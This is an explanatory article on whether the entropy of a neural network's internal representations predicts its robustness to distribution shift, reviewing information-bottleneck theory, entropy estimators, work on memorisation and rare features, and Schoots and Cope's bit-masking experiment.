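# Does the entropy of a model's internal representations predict its robustness to distribution shift?

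## Entropy, bottlenecks and distribution shift

Each layer of a neural network transforms the values it receives, and the values at an intermediate layer form a representation, Z, of the input, X. The part of the network that computes Z from X is the encoder. Entropy measures how many bits of information a representation carries on average. Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

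Accuracy often falls under shift because a model has learned a pattern that holds only in its training data. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, cite a network that learned to tell cows from camels by the background, such as green pasture for cows, rather than by the animal's shape. Ordinary test data do not expose this fault, because the cows in the test set also stand on grass. Developers seldom have a sample of the data a model will receive after deployment, so they would benefit from a quantity they could measure on the training data that predicted failure on other data.

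Entropy is a candidate predictor of robustness because measuring it takes only the encoder and a set of inputs. In *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Schoots and Cope (2023) asked whether the entropy of a model's intermediate representation is related to its robustness to shift, and whether the entropy of a single feature predicts how useful that feature is on new data. Some researchers hold that features that seldom vary are the fragile ones. Others argue that a representation should keep less information about the input, that it should keep more, or that the amount matters little compared with what the information is about. These positions all depend on a few definitions, and several apparent disagreements arise because researchers use one word for different quantities.

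### Entropy, mutual information and the bottleneck objective

Suppose that Z can take only a finite number of values, and let p(z) be the share of inputs for which the encoder produces the value z. The Shannon entropy of Z is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all values of z. An encoder that produces eight values equally often has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that always produces the same value has an entropy of 0. The shares p(z) depend on the inputs as well as on the encoder, so the same encoder can have one entropy on photographs of animals and another on handwritten digits.

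Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write H(X|Z) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Z is known. Then

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, stress two properties of the mutual information I(X;Z). Relabelling the values of Z in any reversible way leaves I(X;Z) unchanged. By the data processing inequality, if each layer depends only on the one before it, no layer can hold more information about X than the previous layer did.

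For a deterministic encoder, I(X;Z) equals H(Z). The encoder always gives the same Z for the same X, so H(Z|X) = 0, and I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) reduces to H(Z). *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) describes this as the typical case for a network in use, although methods such as dropout, which switches off random units, can make the encoder random during training. For a random encoder, H(Z) ≥ I(X;Z), and the difference is noise that the encoder adds.

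The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, turns these quantities into a training aim. With Y for the target that the model should predict, training looks for the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term penalises information that Z carries about the input, and the second rewards information it carries about the target. β sets their relative weight. If the task is to sort photographs into two equally common classes, the ideal representation keeps one bit, the class, and drops the lighting, the background and everything else. For a deterministic encoder, the first term equals H(Z), so the objective penalises the representation's total entropy. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that the trade-off disappears when a network makes no errors, because every layer then holds the full H(Y) bits about the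 target, and keeping more information about the input does not improve prediction.

The information bottleneck objective depends only on the training distribution. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) illustrate the consequence with two single-neuron networks, one that weights both coordinates of its input and one that uses only the second. Both separate the classes perfectly on the given data, so they score the same on the objective. But the network that uses both coordinates misclassifies a slightly noisy input that the other classifies correctly. Mutual information does not depend on distance, so a boundary close to the data scores as well as one far from it. Any link between compression and robustness must therefore come from something else about the data or the training.

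### Total entropy and bit entropy

If Z consists of binary features, each feature also has an entropy of its own. Schoots and Cope compute it for the bit Bᵢ from p, the share of inputs in a dataset for which the bit is 1:

H(Bᵢ) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p).

This bit entropy is 1 when the bit is on for half of the inputs and 0 when it never changes. A bit that is on for one input in a thousand has an entropy of about 0.011. The total entropy H(Z) is the entropy of all the bits taken together as one variable. It cannot exceed the sum of the bit entropies, and it equals that sum only when the bits are independent.

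The sum of the bit entropies can be much larger than the entropy of the whole representation. For example, if a representation consists of 64 copies of one fair coin flip, each bit has the maximum entropy of 1, and the bit entropies add up to 64. But the representation has only two possible values and a total entropy of 1, because any one bit determines the other 63.

A second example keeps the content fixed and changes the code. Suppose an encoder has to pass on one of four equally likely messages. In binary code (00, 01, 10, 11) this takes two bits, each with an entropy of 1. In one-hot code (1000, 0100, 0010, 0001) it takes four bits, each of which is on a quarter of the time and so has an entropy of 0.811. The joint entropy is 2 in both cases. The one-hot bits look less informative individually, but deleting any one of them loses no information, because three zeros among the remaining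 bits identify the missing message. Bit entropy depends on how an encoder spreads its information over its features, so a finding about low-entropy bits does not necessarily apply to low-entropy representations.

Bit entropy is also easier to measure than total entropy. Schoots and Cope chose a model with a discrete channel, a layer that passes only a fixed number of bits from one part of the model to the next, partly because counting is then enough to measure bit entropy. Total entropy is harder to measure even in such a model, because a 64-bit channel has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. Counting values on that set cannot give more than log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, even if the encoder's entropy over all the images it might receive is higher.

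Both quantities differ from predictive entropy, which is the entropy of a model's output probabilities for a single input. Predictive entropy is low when a classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability out. As Schoots and Cope note, researchers use it to detect inputs that lie outside the training distribution. If a classifier for ten equally common classes is always right and always gives the correct class 99% probability, with the rest spread evenly, its predictive entropy is about 0.11 bits on every input. But the chosen class, treated as a representation, has an entropy of log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, because it varies across inputs.

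### Why continuous layers are harder

Most layers in most networks output real numbers, and the definitions above don't work for these. A real number has unlimited digits, and a deterministic layer can pass all of them on. Amjad and Geiger prove that if the input has a continuous distribution, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights under common activation functions (the nonlinear functions that units apply to their inputs), including the sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU. The theorem does not always apply to plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and can make I(X;Z) finite.

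*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* relies on the finite number of possible inputs on a computer to keep mutual information finite. But most networks map distinct inputs to distinct representations, even if these differ only in a late decimal place, so Z identifies the input exactly and I(X;Z) equals log₂ of the number of inputs in the dataset. On 10,000 different images, I(X;Z) would be 13.3 bits whether the model was robust or fragile. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) attributes both this problem and that of infinite mutual information to the capacity of deterministic networks to store information in arbitrarily fine variations of their activations.

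One might turn to differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of Shannon entropy:

h(Z) = −∫ p(z) log₂ p(z) dz,

where p(z) is now a probability density. It does not count bits in the ordinary sense. A variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0, and one spread evenly between 0 and ½ has −1. It also changes with scale. Doubling every value in a layer and halving the weights that read those values leaves each prediction as it was, yet adds one bit per dimension. Nor does it have a lower limit. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, show that it falls towards minus infinity under neural collapse, the tendency of late layers to map all inputs of a class to nearly the same point.

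### Substitutes for the entropy of a continuous layer

Researchers who report the entropy of a continuous layer have therefore measured something else. The oldest substitute is binning. One divides the range of each unit into intervals, replaces each value by its interval, and applies the ordinary formula to the resulting patterns q:

Ĥ = −Σ p̂(q) log₂ p̂(q),

where p̂(q) is the share of the dataset that falls into pattern q. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, works through the limiting cases. With wide bins all the data fall into one pattern and the estimate is 0. With narrow bins every input has its own pattern and the estimate is the log of the dataset's size. In between, if the inputs of each class cluster together and each cluster has its own bin, the estimate equals the entropy of the labels. Binning thus measures how tightly the data cluster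 relative to the width of the bins. In layers with many units the intermediate range is hard to reach. Geiger cites a convolutional network for which even two bins per unit gave nearly every input its own pattern.

Another approach adds random noise ε to the representation, which blurs the fine variations and makes the mutual information finite. For a deterministic encoder,

I(X; Z+ε) = h(Z+ε) − h(ε).

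Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, interpret the result as roughly the log of the number of clusters still distinguishable through the noise. They put the noise inside the network during training, so the measured quantity describes the model as it runs. Small amounts of noise did little harm. On handwritten digits, their network made 50 validation errors without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1 and 2,200 at 0.5. The number of samples needed for the estimate grows exponentially with the number of units. For one modest example, their theorem required four billion samples, but they used four million after checking that the estimate stayed stable.

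A cheaper route bounds the entropy by the variance. Among all distributions with variance σ², the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy, so for a single unit

h(Z) ≤ ½ log₂(2πeσ²),

and with independent Gaussian noise of variance s² the mutual information I(X; Z+ε) is at most ½ log₂(1 + σ²/s²). Ahuja and colleagues use this when they train models to have low entropy: their penalty is the variance, and they add a little noise in the theory to give the entropy a floor. What the penalty measures is spread around the mean. A unit that jumps between two tight clusters far apart carries about one bit, but its variance is large, and the penalty falls on it heavily.

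Nearest-neighbour estimates work from distances between data points. If εᵢ is the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour among N points in d dimensions, the Kozachenko–Leonenko formula, as *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator* (2015) gives it, is

ĥ = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + log V + (d/N) Σ log εᵢ.

V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The method assumes constant density within each small ball. It effectively measures local crowding, so the estimate falls sharply when two points nearly coincide. Harun and colleagues first scale every representation to length 1, which removes the dependence on scale. They keep only the sum of log distances and train their encoder to make it large, which pushes neighbouring points apart.

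The substitute most common in work on language models is matrix-based entropy, which Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, designed so as to avoid estimating a probability distribution at all. In the version of Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, one stacks the representations of N inputs as the rows of a matrix Z, forms the N × N matrix K = ZZᵀ of their inner products, and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, which give the strength of the data along each principal direction. Dividing by their sum turns them into shares pᵢ, and

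S(Z) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

This measure, S, is one of a family that Skean and colleagues define, and the one they mostly use. It is low when a few directions dominate and high when the data spread evenly over many, and doubling all values does not change it. Because S depends on how the information is encoded, it can differ from Shannon entropy even in the simplest cases. For the sixty-four copies of a coin flip, all the data lie along one direction, so S is 0, although the representation carries one bit. For the four equally likely messages, S is 2 bits in one-hot code and 1 bit in binary code with values of −1 and +1, although the Shannon entropy is 2 bits in both.

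The measure also depends on which data points are used. Skean and colleagues compute two different quantities, one over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a single prompt and one over the average representations of many prompts. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) plots the measure layer by layer for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and finds that it starts high, drops, and then climbs to a late peak around layers 27 and 28. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains a second network to turn a model's hidden states into binary codes and computes an entropy from those codes. In Llama 3.2 1B, that entropy grows with the number of preceding tokens until it levels off, and it is higher in deeper layers. The increase with depth does not violate the data processing inequality, because each layer brings in information from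 other positions in the text.

### The dispute over compression

Much depends on the choice of substitute, as became clear in an argument that ran from 2017 to 2019. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks with tanh units on a task with 4,096 possible inputs, and sorted each unit's output into 30 bins. They reported that the layers gain information about the label in a short first phase of training, then lose information about the input in a much longer second phase. They believed this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

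Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 because, as Geiger recounts, they found compression in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks. The outputs of tanh units move towards −1 and +1 during training and collect in the outermost bins, whereas ReLU outputs have no upper limit and spread over more bins as they grow. Saxe and colleagues also found compression in a tanh network that had badly overfitted, and none in a linear network that generalised well. Goldfeed and colleagues then pointed out that the true mutual information in the original networks is either infinite or constant, so only the estimate had fallen. When they repeated the measurement with smaller bins, the curves converged on the full entropy of the input. They concluded that the 2017 plots had tracked a real phenomenon, but that it was the clustering of inputs of the same class rather than a fall in mutual information.

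Geiger's review of some twenty such studies found the evidence for a causal link between compression and generalisation less convincing than the evidence against one, and warned that results from different estimators are not comparable even when their plots have the same axis labels. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which comes from the side that made the original claim, acknowledges the ReLU results and reports that the timing of compression depends on how the weights are initialised. Networks with discrete units avoid the problem of definition, but studies of them gave conflicting results. In one that Geiger describes, which used random binary units and calculated the mutual information exactly, information about the input rose throughout training. In another, with deterministic binary units, it fell while information about the label rose. The debate concerned accuracy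 on new data from the training distribution, so even a clear result would not have shown whether compression predicts robustness to distribution shift.

### Kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" also covers several different things. In the mildest case, called covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. For example, photographs may be blurred, taken in snow or replaced by sketches. Robustness to one covariate shift does not reliably carry over to another. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022), an anonymous workshop submission, separates natural changes such as weather, occlusion and sketches from artificial ones such as noise and compression artefacts. One large version of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, kept about 94% of its accuracy under the natural changes and about 68% under the artificial ones.

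Other shifts change the correlation between a feature and the label. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, from spurious features, whose relation to the label varies. In their standard example, the colour of handwritten digits correlates with the label in training but not at test time, so shape is invariant and colour is spurious. A model that has learned to use colour can do worse than chance if the correlation reverses, even though every shape and every colour appeared in training. A shift can also move features outside the range seen in training, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that for linear classification no method can then guarantee success without further assumptions.

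The task itself may change too. Harun and colleagues train a classifier on one set of categories and test its encoder on data with entirely different categories. The old output layer can't be used on the new categories, so they freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on top of it with labelled examples from the new data. This tests whether the representation still contains the distinctions that the new task needs, but not whether the original decision rule still works, which is what matters when a deployed model encounters snow or a reversed correlation. A representation can easily pass one test and fail the other. For example, an encoder that preserves both shape and colour is useful for a later task about colour, but the original classifier may still rely on colour where it should not. Schoots and Cope's test is closer to covariate shift. Their model picks out an image from a handful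 of candidates using a short binary description. This task needs no labels, so they can move it unchanged from everyday photographs to plant leaves or tissue samples.

### Effective robustness

Comparing models only by their accuracy on shifted data can mislead. In the meta-analysis, an EfficientNet model with 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image benchmark, kept about 81% of that accuracy under natural shifts, while the CLIP model started from 75.5% and kept about 94%. Both therefore scored roughly 71% on the shifted images, even though CLIP lost much less accuracy. Models that do better on the original data also tend to do better on shifted data, so a method that only makes a better classifier can look like a method for robustness.

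Effective robustness, which Schoots and Cope take from work by Taori and colleagues in 2020, corrects for this. One plots accuracy on the shifted data against in-distribution accuracy for many ordinary models and fits a line. The effective robustness of a new model is its height above that line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy.

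Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy in distribution score 50% under a shift, and those with 90% score 65%. The expected score under the shift for a model with 85% accuracy in distribution is then 57.5%. If the model actually scores 62%, its effective robustness is the difference, 4.5 points. An ordinary model with 90% accuracy in distribution scores higher under the shift, at 65%, but its effective robustness is 0.

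The correction is important for experiments on entropy because changing how much information a representation keeps usually changes in-distribution accuracy too. But it can also show a gain when accuracy on shifted data hasn't improved. If an intervention lowers a model's in-distribution accuracy from 90% to 80% and leaves its accuracy on shifted data at 65%, the model now stands 15 points above the line. A gain in effective robustness means more when raw OOD accuracy has also risen.

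## The view that features which seldom vary fail under shift

Schoots and Cope hypothesise that bits with low entropy on the training data are the fragile ones. They illustrate this with photographs from two safari trips that the same people took in different trucks. If knowing which trip a photograph comes from helps with the task, a model will probably become very good at telling the trucks apart. But if a rare tree appears in exactly one photograph, the model may learn the tree's particular pattern of pixels there and still be unable to recognise the tree anywhere else.

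This view is plausible because a feature that seldom varies leaves few examples of either its presence or its absence. In a training set of 50,000 images, a feature with p = 0.5 is on in 25,000 images and off in 25,000. A feature with p = 0.01 has a bit entropy of 0.08 and is on in only 500. Learning when a feature applies requires varied images both with and without it, so the smaller group limits how well a network can learn this. Entropy is therefore a more natural measure here than p, since a feature that is on in 99% of images, and off in only 500, has the same entropy as one that is on in 1%. A rate estimated from 500 images has a standard error about seven times as large as one estimated from 25,000. If a feature is on in a single image, its bit entropy is about 0.0003, and nothing in the training data separates it from everything else in that image.

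Using these counts to predict robustness to distribution shift requires three assumptions: features with few training examples tend to be memorised details of those examples, features with many examples tend to stay useful on new data, and a model loses little without the rare features. In practice, the third assumption requires the rare features to stay rare.

### Rare signals and memorised images

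The extreme case of memorisation is a lookup table, which compares each input with every stored training example and returns the stored label if it finds a match. Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, pointed out that such a table has one internal signal per training example, on for that example and off for all others. To look for similarly rare signals in other models, they compiled three networks that recognise handwritten digits into circuits of logic gates and flipped every signal value that occurred for at most 64 of the 60,000 training images. Training accuracy fell by 1.4% for a network trained for two passes through the data, 20% for one trained for 100 passes, and about 45% for one trained on shuffled labels, which had no real pattern to learn.

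These drops fit the hypothesis, but the same experiments give reasons for caution. The network trained for 100 passes relied far more on rare signals than the one trained for two, yet it classified new digits more accurately (98.2% against 97%). In the network with shuffled labels, about 90% of the training images had no signal value unique to them, slightly more than in the network trained for 100 passes on the true labels. Chatterjee and Mishchenko concluded that rarity by itself is a cruder measure than the effect of flipping the rare signals, because a rare signal may not affect the output.

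Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, derive a link between rarely active units and memorisation for a small denoising network, a simplified version of the networks behind many image generators. If the network has at least as many hidden units as there are training images, and the images differ enough from one another, training can settle on a solution that stores one image in each unit. Each training image then activates almost only its own unit, so in a dataset of n images each such unit is on for 1/n of them. With fewer units and plentiful data, the units capture what similar images have in common, and each image activates several. The contrast also appears in large generators such as Stable Diffusion, where a detector based on how unevenly an image activates the units caught 96% of memorised images with 1%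 false alarms. As with the one-hot code, each unit has low entropy in the memorising case, but the units together still identify every training image.

A feature's bit entropy also doesn't depend on whether its examples are distinct or duplicates. Zhang and colleagues show that a network can memorise an image because the dataset contains many copies of it. A feature that is on in 500 copies of one photograph has the same bit entropy as a feature that is on in 500 different photographs, but the copies give the network only one example to learn from.

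Some networks don't learn rare features at all. In a toy problem in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024), the features that indicated a class had frequencies of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and a network with standard training learned only the most common ones. With Cutout, which blanks out part of each input, the network also learned those with a frequency of 0.15. With CutMix, which pastes part of one example into another and mixes their labels, it learned all of them almost equally well. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) reaches a similar result for Mixup, which blends pairs of examples. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes the same difficulty with rare features in sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into separate features. Having few examples of a feature does make it harder to learn, but a feature that a network never learned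 has no bit that could fail under shift. Augmentation largely removed the problem in the toy case, so the problem seems to come from standard training as much as from rarity.

### Rare features that are reliable

A feature can also be rare and reliable. If a dataset has 100 equally common classes, a feature that marks one class exactly is on in 1% of the images and has an entropy of 0.08 bits, but it may be one of the model's best features.

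Even one example can be enough, as Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show for a linear model in which each feature contributes a fixed amount to the label. Suppose an example contains one rare feature among several common ones. The model can learn the common ones from other examples, and whatever remains of the label must then come from the rare one. Without noise in the labels, the model recovers most of the features that occur in training exactly. With noise of variance σ², the squared error for a rare feature is roughly

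σ² ln d / m,

where m is the number of examples that contain it and d is the total number of features. The error shrinks as m grows, as the low-entropy hypothesis would predict, but if the labels are clean it is small even at m = 1.

Zhou and colleagues then trained neural networks to add up the numbers that three images stand for. Ten handwritten characters appeared only once each in training, and every test example contained two of them. A network that processed each image separately and summed the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it memorised the training data, and 2.87 when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented memorisation. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer onwards had a loss of about 23 in both cases. Because the test reused the same ten images, it shows that a feature learned from one example can still work in new combinations, but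 not that a network would recognise the safari tree from another side.

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers a more general reason to keep rare features. Most collections of images and text contain many kinds of example that occur only a few times. To come close to the best possible accuracy on such data, a model may have to memorise the labels of atypical examples, because it has few similar ones to learn from. It will also memorise useless and mislabelled examples, and according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, how strongly an example is memorised does not distinguish these from the useful ones.

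In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of what a model loses without its rarely used parts. They removed directions in a model's weights along which changes have little effect on the loss averaged over many examples. These are mostly directions that only a few examples use. In an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images, the share of those labels that it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, the same procedure nearly ended the recitation of memorised text and left logical reasoning at 95–106% of its previous level, but arithmetic fell to 66–74% and recall of facts to 74–86%. Recall fell most for the rarest kinds of fact, with a drop of 78% for the names of companies' chief executives.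 The rarely used directions contained mostly noise from the random labels in the image classifier, but in the language model they also contained knowledge.

### Common features that fail

The trucks in the safari example support this view less strongly than they appear to. A model may recognise both trucks perfectly, but that won't help on a third trip with a third truck. The number of examples affects how well a network can learn to detect a feature, but not whether the feature will mean the same thing elsewhere.

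*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a simple setting in which a network learns a spurious feature first because its signal is stronger. This feature gives the right answer for most of the training data, and the network then memorises the remaining examples using noise unique to each. Removing the memorised details would leave the spurious feature in place. With two equally common classes, the spurious feature's bit entropy could be close to 1, so a rule that discards low-entropy bits would keep it.

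This objection has less force in Schoots and Cope's own task, because there are no class labels for a feature to be spuriously correlated with. A bit is useful there if it differs between the candidate images and both halves of the model use it the same way. But a common feature can still stop varying when the data changes. A bit for blue sky might be on for half of a set of holiday photographs but for none of a set of tissue samples, so it couldn't help tell the tissue samples apart.

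### Features that become common

A model can also lose accuracy after a shift because a feature that was rarely on in training becomes common. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of the images in which a certain feature is on. If the feature is on in 1% of the training images, these errors lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. If it is on in half of the images after a shift, the errors lower accuracy by 10 points.

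In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or random noise, to a few training images of one class. With some patterns, one to three such images among 50,000 or more were enough for the network to associate the pattern with the class. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when the researchers added the pattern to every test image. They also cite an earlier classifier whose training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. It gave any picture with a pink background a higher probability of showing him.

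This is good evidence that rare features can do harm under shift, although the fault differs from the one in the safari example. Here the network recognised the pattern in new images, where it was identical each time, but had learned a false association with it. Weight decay weakened these false associations, but it also ruined the useful rare features in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Suppressing rare features in general seems to affect useful and harmful ones alike, so whether it helps depends on which kind the model has more of.

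The effect of a shift also depends on which features change. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove that a hypothesis that depends on few features will generalise to a new distribution if the training and new distributions overlap enough on the features that are in fact relevant and those the hypothesis uses. The distributions may differ without limit on all other features. They overlap poorly on a feature that is rare in training and common afterwards. A model can safely ignore such a feature if it is irrelevant, as the low-entropy hypothesis would suggest. If the feature is relevant, ignoring it causes little error in training but much more after the shift.

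### An idealised game

Schoots and Cope also give a theoretical argument for high-entropy bits, using a simplified version of their task. An encoder receives an image and sends b bits, each of which is 1 if a certain feature is present and 0 otherwise. A receiver gets these bits and k candidate images, and has to pick out the one the encoder received. The two agree beforehand on what each bit stands for, and the receiver can check the features of every candidate without error.

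Let q be the share of all images that have a given code. If the original has this code, each of the other k − 1 candidates also has it with probability q. If m of them do, the receiver has to guess among m + 1 images and is right with probability 1/(m + 1). Averaging over m gives

P(win | code) = Σ C(k−1, m) qᵐ (1 − q)^(k−1−m) / (m + 1) = [1 − (1 − q)^k] / (kq),

where C(k−1, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the k − 1 other candidates. The original has this code with probability q, so the q in the denominator cancels when one adds up all 2^b codes:

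P(win) = (1/k) Σ [1 − (1 − q)^k].

Each term of this sum is the probability that at least one of the k candidates has a particular code. The sum is therefore the expected number of different codes among the candidates, and the chance of winning is that number divided by k.

Suppose there are three candidates and each code has two independent bits. If each bit is on half of the time, each of the four codes has probability q = 0.25. The candidates then have 2.31 different codes on average, and the receiver wins with probability 0.771. If each bit is on 90% of the time, the codes have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The average number of different codes falls to 1.52, and the probability of winning falls to 0.505. A receiver that guesses without a message wins with probability 0.333.

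Schoots and Cope take the derivative of P(win) with respect to the frequency of one feature and find that it is zero at 0.5. This makes 0.5 a stationary point, which could be a maximum or a minimum. One more step settles the matter. The second derivative of 1 − (1 − q)^k with respect to q is

−k(k − 1)(1 − q)^(k−2),

which is negative for q below 1, so each term is a concave function of q. The values of q add up to 1, and a sum of identical concave functions under that constraint is largest when all the values are equal. Every code then has a probability of 1/2^b, which is the case exactly when the bits are independent and each is on half of the time.

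In this game, the bits need to be independent as well as on half of the time. Two identical bits that are on half of the time have the maximum entropy of 1 each, but they produce only two codes and give a win probability of 0.583. Two independent bits that are on 80% of the time have an entropy of only 0.72 each, but give a win probability of 0.628. A variety of codes across the whole message improves the chance of winning, and high bit entropies help only as far as they contribute to that variety.

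### From the game to trained models

The result can explain why a good encoder would use high-entropy bits on its training data, but it implies nothing about how those bits behave on other data, because the game has only one distribution.

Even on the training distribution, high-entropy bits have almost no advantage in long codes. If 64 independent bits are each on 10% of the time, with an entropy of 0.47 per bit, two random images share a code about three times in a million. A receiver with 20 candidates would then win more than 99.99% of games, so bits with maximum entropy could hardly do better. Schoots and Cope's measurements are partly consistent with this. In their models with 8, 16 or 32 bits, every bit had an entropy above 0.8, while entropies varied widely in models with 64 bits or more. But entropies also tended to be higher with fewer candidates. We would expect the opposite from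 the game, because shared codes cause more errors when there are more candidates. Their 64-bit models with 20 candidates were right only 66% of the time on average, which suggests that most errors came from mistakes in computing and matching features, which the game assumes the networks do perfectly.

Training can even lower entropy. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) gave a sender an 8-bit number and gave the receiver some of its bits. The sender could have transmitted all eight bits, but after successful training the entropy of its messages was close to the number of bits the receiver lacked, except when the receiver already had the whole number and ignored the messages. When the task was to sort pairs of handwritten digits into classes, the entropy stayed well below the channel's limit of 10 bits and tended to be near the minimum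 needed for the number of classes. These figures are for whole messages rather than single bits. Still, if an encoder with 64 bits sends little more than the task requires, many of its bits could be nearly constant without being memorised details.

High-entropy bits don't have to describe anything meaningful in an image. A hash assigns each image a fixed but arbitrary string of bits, and a hash that used all codes equally often would be an optimal strategy in the game. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) treats this as a real risk in games with photographs. In *How agents see things* (2018), Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a sender and a receiver to pick one of two photographs in a related game, then replaced the photographs with random noise. The receiver still chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random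 noise is an extreme distribution shift, so a model can be robust in such a game without having learned any concepts. Their sender saw both images and could compare them, whereas Schoots and Cope's encoder receives only the original.

Schoots and Cope tried to prevent trivial features, such as specific pixel values, by applying small random rotations, shifts, zooms and contrast changes to the training images. They did this separately for the encoder and the receiver, so that exact pixel values would no longer match. But these changes barely alter an image's average colour, and a bit encoding it could easily be on in half of the images.

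## The bit-masking experiment

Schoots and Cope tested their hypothesis on models whose two halves are connected only by a string of bits. They overwrote some of the bits in each trained model and measured how its accuracy changed on images like its training images and on quite different ones. Overwriting the highest-entropy bits usually reduced accuracy severely. The evidence that low-entropy bits are harmful is weaker, because overwriting bits at random often helped about as much as overwriting those with the lowest entropy.

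### The encoder, the channel and the receiver

The encoder is a convolutional network, which builds up features from small patches of an image. It takes a 32 × 32 pixel colour image and produces one real number for each bit of the code. The channel turns these numbers into bits and passes them to the receiver, which Schoots and Cope call the distinguisher. The receiver also gets k candidate images in random order, including the one the encoder received.

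The receiver has its own convolutional network, with separate weights, that reduces each candidate to 128 numbers. The receiver attaches the code to each of these summaries and feeds all k into a small transformer, a network that can compare its inputs with one another. The transformer scores every candidate, and the one with the highest score is the model's answer. Because the receiver processes every candidate the same way, a model trained with three candidates can also run with five.

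The encoder and receiver train together, which requires a channel that responds smoothly to small changes in the encoder's output. A hard threshold doesn't, so during training the channel adds random noise to each number a and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(a+ε)),

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At test time there is no noise, and the channel sends 1 if the sigmoid's output is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

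Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this kind of channel in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The noise pushes the encoder towards clear zeros and ones. When a is 0, the noise typically moves r by about 0.12 around its central value of 0.5, but when a is 5, r is about 0.993 and the noise moves it by only about 0.003. Foerster and colleagues found that messages do not become discrete without noise. A little noise is enough unless sending extra information is beneficial, in which case more is needed. Cope and Schoots had already used the same noise level in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), where they say that switching to hard bits at test time does not reduce accuracy.

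### The models and the new datasets

Schoots and Cope trained 54 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They ran each of 16 combinations of code length (64, 128, 256 or 512 bits) and k (3, 5, 10 or 20) three times, and added six models from earlier runs. They trained each model for 10 passes through the training images. Three models did not meet the convergence criterion, an 80% reduction in loss, which left 51.

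The masking tests excluded the models with 8-, 16- and 32-bit codes, because every bit in these shorter codes had high entropy and there was little to compare.

The 51 models varied greatly in quality. With three candidates, where guessing gives 33%, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 87% and 91% for every code length. With 20 candidates and 512 bits, the mean was 48% and the standard deviation 34 points, so the same settings had produced both good and poor models. Longer codes often did worse. With 10 candidates, for example, mean accuracy was 87% for 64 bits but 58% for 128. A longer channel can carry everything a shorter one can, so the weaker models had enough capacity but had probably failed to learn to use it.

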